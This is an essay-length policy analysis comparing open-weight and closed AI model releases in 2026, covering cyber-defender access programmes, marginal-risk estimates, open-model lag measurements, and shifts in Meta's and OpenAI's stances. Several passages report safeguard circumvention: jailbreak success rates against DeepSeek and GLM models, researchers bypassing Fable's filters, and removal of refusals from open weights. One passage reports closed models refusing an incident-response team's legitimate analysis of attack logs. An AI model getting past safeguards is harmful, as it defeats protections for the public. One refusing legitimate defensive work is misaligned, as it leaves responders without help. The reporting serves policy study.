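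OpenAI bases access to its models for security work on the user's identity. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access. When a user asked for working attack code for a publicly known flaw, the ordinary model refused. The version for vetted defenders wrote the code and a practice server to try it on, but wouldn't use it on a live target. The most permissive version, which OpenAI offered to defenders of critical infrastructure, also tested it on a live target. OpenAI says this version is not much more capable than the ordinary one and differs mainly in what it will agree to do.

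Monitoring for abuse reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, and says this has hurt it with customers. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what someone's agent is doing, but he also wants labs to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. In that mode, Meta could still act on account details or a victim's complaint, but it would lack the most direct evidence of misuse.

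### Claude Mythos, released in stages

Keeping the weights also lets a developer choose who gets a model first. Anthropic did this with its Mythos models in 2026:

1. On 7 April, it gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million of free use.
2. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.
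3. On 2 June, it announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.
4. On 9 June, it released a newer model in two versions. Trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. The public got Fable 5, which passed risky requests to a weaker model.
5. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, after Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.
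6. On 1 July, Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the reported trick more than 99% of the time. Some American organisations had already regained Mythos 5.
7. In August, Anthropic widened defenders' access again and created a $35 million fund of free use for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).
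8. On 6 October, it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

The first three steps gave defenders a head start that an open release could not have given them. The fifth and sixth show that a developer can withdraw a model from every user and repair it, which nobody could have done with Kimi K3. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests.

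Some people with no model to sell also thought the restriction was right. The independent developer Simon Willison wrote that it "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*).

Zuckerberg has proposed something similar. He wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that engineers can strengthen important systems before criminals have the same tools. The difference is that he doesn't want the public to wait. He argues that delaying American models by even a month could help foreign rivals overtake them.

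The head start reached few of those who need one. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced security tools. At the time it had chosen about 200, which is one in 500 even if only 100,000 needed them.

### How closed is closed?

The letter's signatories warn that outsiders can breach a closed model, and someone had done so that spring. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. As far as these reports show, they could use the model but did not obtain its weights. A company can cut off an intruder who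 is using its service. If somebody stole the weights, the company could no more stop their use than the maker of an open model can, and the public still couldn't study the model.

Rivals can also catch up. On 7 May, a month after the first step, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders, and tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI restricted its version too, so defenders kept their head start. But Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Copying shortens the time this takes. Amodei says that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier.

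Holding a model back gives defenders time. The 75 patches out of 530 suggest that a few months may not be enough, but also that defenders would have been worse off with no head start.

The strongest example in favour of open weights comes from Hugging Face, which was broken into in July. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents, its security team first tried leading closed models, which refused because the records were full of attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

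Zuckerberg cites the case and says Hugging Face used open models to patch vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) instead describes using one to investigate the attack. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in praising them, but its account is restrained. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines and adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models.

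Anthropic and OpenAI can reply that their programmes for vetted defenders exist to solve this problem. Those programmes would help a company that had passed the checks before it was attacked, but one that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night and hasn't applied would be better off with a model it had already downloaded.

Choosing who gets access also gives a developer power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and noted that the labs earn money from the customers they select. A security firm that Anthropic turned down would have to compete with firms that could find flaws much faster.

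The June recall is awkward for both camps because it showed both that withdrawal works and what the letter's signatories mean by a single point of failure. One government order cut off customers worldwide for nearly three weeks, and some European lawmakers called this an American "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It said that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack code that had alarmed the government. Customers could not check this against Fable because it was switched off.

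### Would mandatory testing protect the leaders?

In an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wrote that the release of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high safety standards. He says open and closed models should face the same tests, and that those tests should be used to judge whether open models carry extra risk.

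David Sacks, an AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls this regulatory capture. According to Fortune, he accuses Anthropic of using fear to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. In July he wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Amodei replies that he has never called for a ban on open weights. He concedes that banning Chinese open models would protect American companies from competition, but says that was never his goal and that a ban wouldn't stop criminals.

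His critics could still object that a test that applies to everyone can be much harder for one side to pass. If a closed model fails after release, its developer can add a filter and keep the model available, as Anthropic did in June. An open model would have to be safe from the first day, even if someone tries to remove its safeguards. A strict test could therefore keep the most capable open models off the market without a ban.

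If open models really are more dangerous, though, they should do worse on a fair test, just as unsafe cars do worse on a fair crash test. The important questions are whether the test measures danger accurately and who designs it.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would exempt small companies. Its rules would cover only developers that meet both of these conditions:

- They build models that take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train.
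- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A startup with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt, so the rules would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest competitors. This weakens the charge of capture, but it also weakens the rules, because the startup could train a model well above the computing threshold and publish the weights without having to take the test. Anthropic recognises part of this problem, saying that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on abilities may then make more sense. But such a threshold could reach small companies, and the worry about capture would return.

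The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's own proposal describes some elements, above all the overriding of other laws, in much more detail than how anyone would measure risk, where the thresholds would be or who would assess it. A company could benefit a good deal from such a system if the parts it liked came into force years before the parts that constrained it.

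The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the concerns about cyberattacks in Amodei's post credible, but thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers.

The letter's signatories are also asking the government for things that would help them. They want it to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, which would increase demand for Nvidia's chips. They also defend the legitimacy of distillation, a technique that lets a company catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI more cheaply.

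### What each side sells

Meta makes most of its money from advertising and hopes that people will also use its AI agents. Free, capable models make it harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to charge high prices, which hurts them more than it hurts Meta. Zuckerberg's argument about power also favors Meta. He writes that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so institutions will gain at the expense of individuals if those labs lead, and that individuals will gain if Meta's principles lead instead. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta.

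Mistral, a French developer that signed the letter, builds custom models for businesses and governments. Many of its customers want a model they can adapt and run on their own computers, so restrictions on open weights would threaten its business.

Nvidia and Microsoft make money from both open and closed models. Nvidia sells chips to developers of closed models and to people who run open ones, and it was one of Anthropic's first partners in the Mythos programme. Microsoft rents out computers on which customers can run open models and sells access to Claude.

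| Company | What it sells | What it gains from open weights | What it gains from closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | More people who need chips to run models | Large orders from closed developers |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | Customers who rent computers to run models | Sales of access to closed models |
| Meta | Advertising and AI agents | Pressure on competitors' prices | Control of the models it keeps on its own service |
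| Mistral | Custom models | Customers who want to run and change their own model | Less, since its customers value control |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Paid access to closed models | Little, and cheaper competition | Most of their revenue |

Anthropic charged its Mythos partners nothing at first, but planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A customer may not be able to tell whether a company is restricting a model for safety or to sell it at a premium. But if a competitor gave away an equally safe model, a company concerned with revenue would mind very much, while one concerned only with safety would have no reason to.

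## Which release policy leads to less harm?

Publishing the weights of a model that can explain how to grow a virus adds little danger if a library book explains it just as well. The harm that matters for release policy is the extra harm a release makes possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk and propose a six-step test for it. Most of them worked at universities, but a few worked at Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, which have an interest in open models.

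The test takes one threat at a time. For a novice who wants help with biology, it would go roughly like this:

1. Identify the threat. Someone with no laboratory training wants to make a dangerous virus and uses an open model as a tutor.
2. Work out the existing risk. The same person could use a search engine or a textbook. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information they would need.
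3. List the existing defences. The novice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can turn away suspicious customers.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds risk. The best evidence would come from comparing novices who have a model with similar novices who don't.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk. Governments could make suppliers check their customers more carefully, but a vaccine would still take a long time to reach everyone.
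6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. A result for this year's models may not hold for next year's.

The answer also depends on what the open model replaces. If the alternative is a closed service with the same abilities, the release adds only the harm that the service's refusals, monitoring and bans would have prevented. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that those defences work.

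The number of people who try matters as well as how much the model helps each of them. Say that N₀ people a year would try without the release, each with a chance p₀ of succeeding, and that N₁ people would try with it, each with a chance p₁. The expected number of extra successes a year is

N₁p₁ − N₀p₀

Suppose that without the open model, 200 people a year would try to cause harm, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that the release raises the number of people to 300 and the chance to 0.12%. Expected successes then rise from 0.2 a year to 0.36, or from one every five years to about one every three. The extra people account for three-quarters of the increase. An experiment can estimate how much a model helps someone, but not how many more people would try.

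Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their test and found that only one covered every step. They then assessed two threats themselves and judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools, but considerable risk in the making of fake sexual images of real people.

The judgement about software flaws depended on two assumptions, that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that stronger models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The second has been hard to maintain since Mythos Preview, and the first may hold only until somebody publishes a comparable model.

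### Novices in a laboratory

Leading language models beat experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether such models help novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the 153 novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

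The researchers registered their statistical plan before they learned who had received AI help, and independent judges decided who had succeeded, so they had little room to choose a convenient result. Written tests don't measure manual skill or whether a beginner knows what to ask.

A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. Suppose half the novices had AI help, and 10% of those without it completed the tasks. If AI help doubled that rate to 20%, the trial would have about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. So the result is good evidence that these models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they didn't help at all.

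The models in the trial are also out of date. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored higher in April 2026 than OpenAI's o3 or Claude Opus 4, which were leading closed models in mid-2025. Anyone can now download a model that is more capable, at least in general, than many that were available during the trial.

The trial's result bears on both open and closed models, though the trial didn't compare them. If AI gives a novice no useful help, publishing the weights adds no risk of this kind. If newer models do help, the added risk depends on how much of that help a closed service would have blocked.

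### How much time a restriction buys

Keeping a model closed protects people from misuse of its abilities only until someone publishes a model that can do the same things. In the newest estimate of that delay, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka takes an open model's score on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it.

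On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so an estimate depends partly on when someone makes it.

Other groups have used different tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry did so for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models, most fully in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, published its own estimate in *The State of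 Open Source AI* (2026).

| Who measured | When | Ability | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
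| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

Mozilla advocates for open models and would like them to be close behind, but its estimate nearly matches Epoch's, so its interest doesn't seem to have distorted this number much.

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up at hacking.

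Developers' own comparisons can be more flattering than outside tests. Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. On a private CAISI programming test that developers could not have prepared for, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. CAISI judged it significantly weaker on that test than even Opus 4.6.

The lag gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time". Under its Mythos programme, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software by late May. At the early pace of repairs, the maintainers would patch about 200 of these in four months and about 350 in seven. Repairs probably sped up after the early reports.

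Anthropic's own researchers say that this period is over. On 29 September, less than six months after the company announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic has an interest in drawing attention to a rival's dangers, but this conclusion also limits what it can claim for restricted access, because it means the benefit lasted only months.

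A security fix may not protect users straight away. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can read a fix and work out the flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to use the preparation time to speed up their updates as well as to find flaws.

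### What the Chinese models could do

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July, before publishing the weights. That gave the British and American institutes time to test it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
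|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target program, out of 41 | not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 finished the network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven. An attacker with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But the simulated network had no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first few failures might alert the security staff.

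Price also affects how often an attacker can try. AISI estimated that one long run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was the weakest of these at the attack, and its low price only partly makes up for that.

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to lead, so its reports on Chinese models warrant some caution. However, Britain's institute reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2, and CAISI's report includes findings in the model's favour. For example, none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried tricked GLM-5.2 into working for someone other than its user.

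### Refusals that a user can remove

CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2025), reported that in the same government tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its refusals. The American models tested complied with 8%.

By July 2026, GLM-5.2 was refusing most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI used such tricks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking and biology tasks. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated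 tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of release policy from how hard each developer tried to make its model safe. They compare Chinese open models with American closed ones, but DeepSeek could have trained its model to refuse far more requests and still published the weights. A cleaner comparison would test the same model under both policies.

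Better training would only partly help, because someone with the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

Before OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous attackers could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss as well-funded attackers might, to make it as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking. They gave it a web browser for the biology training and security puzzles for the hacking training. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both fields.

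OpenAI wanted to release the model and set the threshold itself, but its method was demanding, and few attackers could match its equipment and expertise. However, the result only covers what someone could do with 2025 techniques, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better techniques.

The company also made a marginal-risk argument. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of its biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well. This argument is sensible for a single release, but it would be risky for the whole industry to rely on it. If each of ten releases adds 5% to what an attacker could do with the best earlier open model, each increase looks marginal, but together they add 63%. A developer could avoid this problem by also comparing its model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do in 2023.

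Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that this made open models more resistant to tampering. Someone who removes a filtered model's refusals still has to teach it the missing knowledge. Filtering looks more promising for biology than for hacking, since a model that is good at repairing code needs to know how code fails. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from giving the model the missing documents to read.

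### Counting real misuse

The clearest documented harm from open weights has come from image generators. Kapoor and colleagues describe how, by early 2024, people had used them to make vast numbers of fake sexual images of others without their consent. Photo-editing software had made this possible for decades, but it took skill. With an open model, one person can tune a version to a particular victim, and others can then use it with little effort, some on an ordinary phone. The maker of a closed image generator can block such requests for everyone at once.

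There is little public evidence on hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Even that case may not involve open weights, because open-source agent software can run on a closed model.

Developers of closed models can find misuse much more easily, since every request passes through their computers. Suppose criminals misuse a closed service 1,000 times in a year and open models another 1,000 times. If the developer catches 30% of the misuse of its service, while investigators trace 1% of the misuse of open models, the public will hear of 300 cases involving the closed service and 10 involving open models. Closed models would look 30 times as dangerous, even though both kinds were misused equally often.

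The developer's count of abuse cases is also incomplete. Security engineers routinely search programs for flaws, and attackers do the same as a first step, so a developer monitoring use may not be able to distinguish between them. The developer also chooses which cases to publish. Publishing them makes its monitoring look effective, but also reveals to customers and regulators that criminals use the product.

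In its first public account of the July break-in at the company, Hugging Face wrote that it couldn't tell whether the attacking agents ran on a closed or an open model. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, and METR could reconstruct what they had done because OpenAI held their records. If the attacker had run an open model on its own computers, investigators might never have seen such records.

In the same account, the company says its staff closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It doesn't credit an open model with any of this work, although Zuckerberg claims the company relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities".

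GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate the break-in because it would work with attack code, and CAISI is worried about that same behavior. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026), "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." His business depends on open models, and attackers could also use them without asking permission.

The evidence on hacking favours giving the strongest models to defenders first and publishing comparable weights later, if at all. The case for restriction weakens once a comparable open model exists, because keeping another one closed denies attackers very little. Z.ai seems to have accepted some of this reasoning. Axios reported in mid-August that the company was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, although CAISI was assessing it as an open-weight model about five weeks later.

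For biology, the evidence is too weak to favour either policy with much confidence. The laboratory trial is reassuring about older models, but a mistake could be far worse than a wave of hacking, and nobody could undo the release. That is a reason to test a model with novices before publishing its weights, since discovering a danger a year later would be too late.

### Power and other harms

None of this evidence measures the concentration of power. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to let more people decide what AI behaviour is acceptable and to increase competition among companies that build on them. They doubt that open models would do much to reduce concentration among the makers of chips and computing services. Their test covers deliberate misuse and excludes scenarios in which AI itself takes over. They say the test can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't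 weigh the benefits against the risks.

The lag between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how well open models protect people from losing access. When the American government's order shut off Fable 5 in June, a customer could have switched to an open model that was some months behind. On Raschka's December figures, that customer would lose about three months of progress, or about six if they insisted on an American model. With a shorter lag, a restriction gives defenders less time, but anyone cut off by a company or government has a better alternative.

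Depending on open models can also give someone else influence. NIST found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Users with the weights can retrain a model to remove such a slant, but few are likely to check for it.

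The lag is a poor measure of the danger that worries Zuckerberg most, which is that a lab will keep its best model for itself. Raschka compares open models only with closed models that the public can use, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An open model could be three months behind the best released model and much further behind the best unreleased one.

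## Do the claims change when the claimants' interests change?

In August 2026 Zuckerberg warned against labs keeping their most powerful models to themselves. Two months later Meta launched Muse Wonder, its most capable series of models, and did not publish the weights.

A change in developers' interests can help show whether their safety claims rest on evidence or on those interests. If evidence convinced someone that open models are safer, they should still believe it when openness begins to cost them money, but a belief that rests on their interests should change when those interests do.

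In real cases, evidence and interests often change together, so it is hard to tell which one changed the claim. Once people could download Kimi K3, a stronger model than Meta's Muse Spark, publishing Muse Spark became less dangerous, since it gave attackers little they couldn't already get. It also became cheaper for Meta, since customers had a free alternative. A claim that changes with a developer's interests may still be true, but the developer's word is then poor evidence for it.

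### Meta opens, closes and opens again

In July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that "open source AI will be safer than the alternatives", in a memo quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* He argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check. That year he also said that giving away Llama, Meta's family of models at the time, didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access, according to Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*.

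A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. On a call with investors the same day, he also gave a commercial reason. He said some models had become too big for most people to run, so sharing them might be "primarily helping competitors". He denied that his thinking had changed much.

Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it launched the model in April 2026, and cited safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). On 10 August it published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark within weeks.

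| Date | What Meta did | Meta's explanation | Commercial explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Defended open release of Llama | Well-resourced institutions can check bad actors | Meta's income didn't depend on selling access |
| July 2025 | Said it would be more selective | Superintelligence brings new dangers, and huge models are impractical to share | Sharing would help competitors |
| April 2026 | Kept Muse Spark closed | Safety | The model was good enough to sell |
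| August 2026 | Opened Glimmer and promised Muse Spark | Power should be spread widely | Meta trailed OpenAI and Anthropic and wanted to stand out |
| October 2026 | Opened Muse Spark but kept Muse Wonder closed | Safety and performance | Muse Wonder was the new product |

Meta kept its promise of a release "within weeks" after about nine weeks. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, a version with additional safety training that met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert concludes that it was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with stronger safety behaviour and a score about one point lower on an index of general ability. By the time of the release, Meta had moved on to version 1.3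 and to Muse Wonder, which came out on 12 October.

Meta offers Muse Wonder through its paid service for developers and its programming tool, Muse Code (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

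Sina's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026) calls Meta's decision not to open-source its strongest model the opposite of what Zuckerberg had said on a podcast five weeks earlier, that it was extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models without making them public. That is a little unfair, because anyone can pay to use Muse Wonder, so it isn't secret, and selling access to it is compatible with the warning in his August essay. The decision is much harder to reconcile with his 2024 memo, which said that open source in particular was safer.

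Zuckerberg can also point out that Meta never promised to open everything. In 2023, when it was promoting open models, it withheld a speech generator called Voicebox because of the risk of misuse. He also said on a podcast in 2024 that opening models might become unsafe if their capabilities changed enough. So at least some of the caution of 2025 dates from before Meta had something to sell.

Both explanations predict much the same behaviour. A company worried about misuse would keep its strongest model closed and publish weaker ones, and so would a company that wanted to sell its strongest model. Suppose someone initially thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and expects a company guided by safety to keep its best model closed 80% of the time and one guided by commerce to do so 90% of the time. Seeing Meta keep Muse Wonder closed should raise their probability for the commercial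 explanation only from 50% to 53%.

According to Lambert, the licence for Muse Spark Open requires a company with revenue above $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta before using the model in its products, and anyone who uses the model has to display the words "Built with Muse". Neither condition would hinder a criminal, but both make sense as ways to earn money and build a brand. This shows that commercial interests shaped the release, though safety may also have played a part.

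Kitson suggests that European law was another motive, because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork. The exemption probably explains little, because it doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, and Lambert thinks the restrictions in Meta's licence make the model "extremely not open-source" by software developers' usual standards.

Meta also promised in August to give its board authority over the safety criteria for future releases. The board could in principle stop Zuckerberg from loosening the criteria when it suits the business, but he controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

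A better test would be a case in which safety and profit favored different decisions. If Meta built a model that was well ahead of its rivals but clearly harmless, it would have a commercial reason to withhold the weights but no safety reason, so withholding them would support the commercial explanation.

### OpenAI from GPT-2 to the letter

In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2 and said it would not release the full version because people might use it maliciously, for example to write fake news. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no product to sell, so a wish to protect sales can't explain the decision, though critics accused it of seeking publicity.

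OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then it had set up a profit-making arm and taken a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft. So its first reversal was towards openness, just as its commercial interests were growing, which is some evidence that the original concern was sincere.

Its next model, GPT-3, was a product. In *OpenAI API* (2020), the company gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights:

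- The income would help to pay for its research.
- Few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily.

Zuckerberg gave investors a version of the second reason five years later. OpenAI was unusually frank in putting money first. It was still fairly frank in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which cites both competition and safety as reasons for not describing how OpenAI built the model.

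On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's. Eleven days later, Sam Altman wrote in an online Q&A that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. The competitive pressure was obvious, and it is hard to think of a safety discovery in those eleven days that would explain his remark.

OpenAI later behaved better. In July 2025 Altman postponed the promised open model for more safety tests, and the company tried to measure the worst that attackers could do with it before publishing gpt-oss in August. OpenAI didn't have those results when it decided to publish an open model, so they don't explain why it changed its mind about openness. But the tests could have stopped the release, so they are evidence that safety mattered to the company.

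OpenAI signed the open-weights letter in July 2026, after the first version came out. Its interests had changed again by then. In June the American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forlini and other journalists that OpenAI had to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried about officials deciding which models companies could offer. A closed developer with that worry has a reason to oppose a ban on open models, whether or not it thinks they are safe.

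### Who signed and who didn't

The letter first appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft organised it and 235 companies had signed by early August. The table sorts the best-known signatories by what they mainly sell.

| Main business | On the first list | On the expanded list | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell | – | – |
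| Cloud and computing services | Microsoft, IBM | Amazon | – |
| Software that uses AI models | Box, ServiceNow, Replit, Perplexity, Palantir | – | – |
| Computer security | CrowdStrike | – | – |
| Open-weight models, or hosting for them | Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI, Reflection, Hugging Face | – | – |
| Investment in startups | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Emergence Capital | – | – |
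| Access to their own closed models | Meta, which also publishes some weights | OpenAI, Google | Anthropic |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reported that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta is an exception, or close to one, because it had begun selling access to Muse Spark that month and didn't publish any version of the weights until October. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described the model as nearly level with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the report is right about Meta only if "frontier" means the very best. Microsoft is also an exception because it sells access to Claude, though Anthropic makes the model.

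Still, most of the first signatories had clear reasons to want cheap, plentiful models. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could put some pressure on prices, which he said everyone in the industry would welcome. Nvidia's reason has been getting stronger, because OpenAI and Anthropic are designing their own chips to depend on it less. Forlini expects that users of open models could eventually become Nvidia's main customers, since, as Tom's Hardware points out, they generally don't design their own chips.

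Self-interest therefore predicts the first list of signatories quite well, but it predicts the expanded list less well, because OpenAI and Google sell closed models and signed anyway. However, signing didn't commit anyone to publish anything, and Huang himself wrote that the world needs both kinds of model, so a company could keep all its best weights private and lose nothing by signing.

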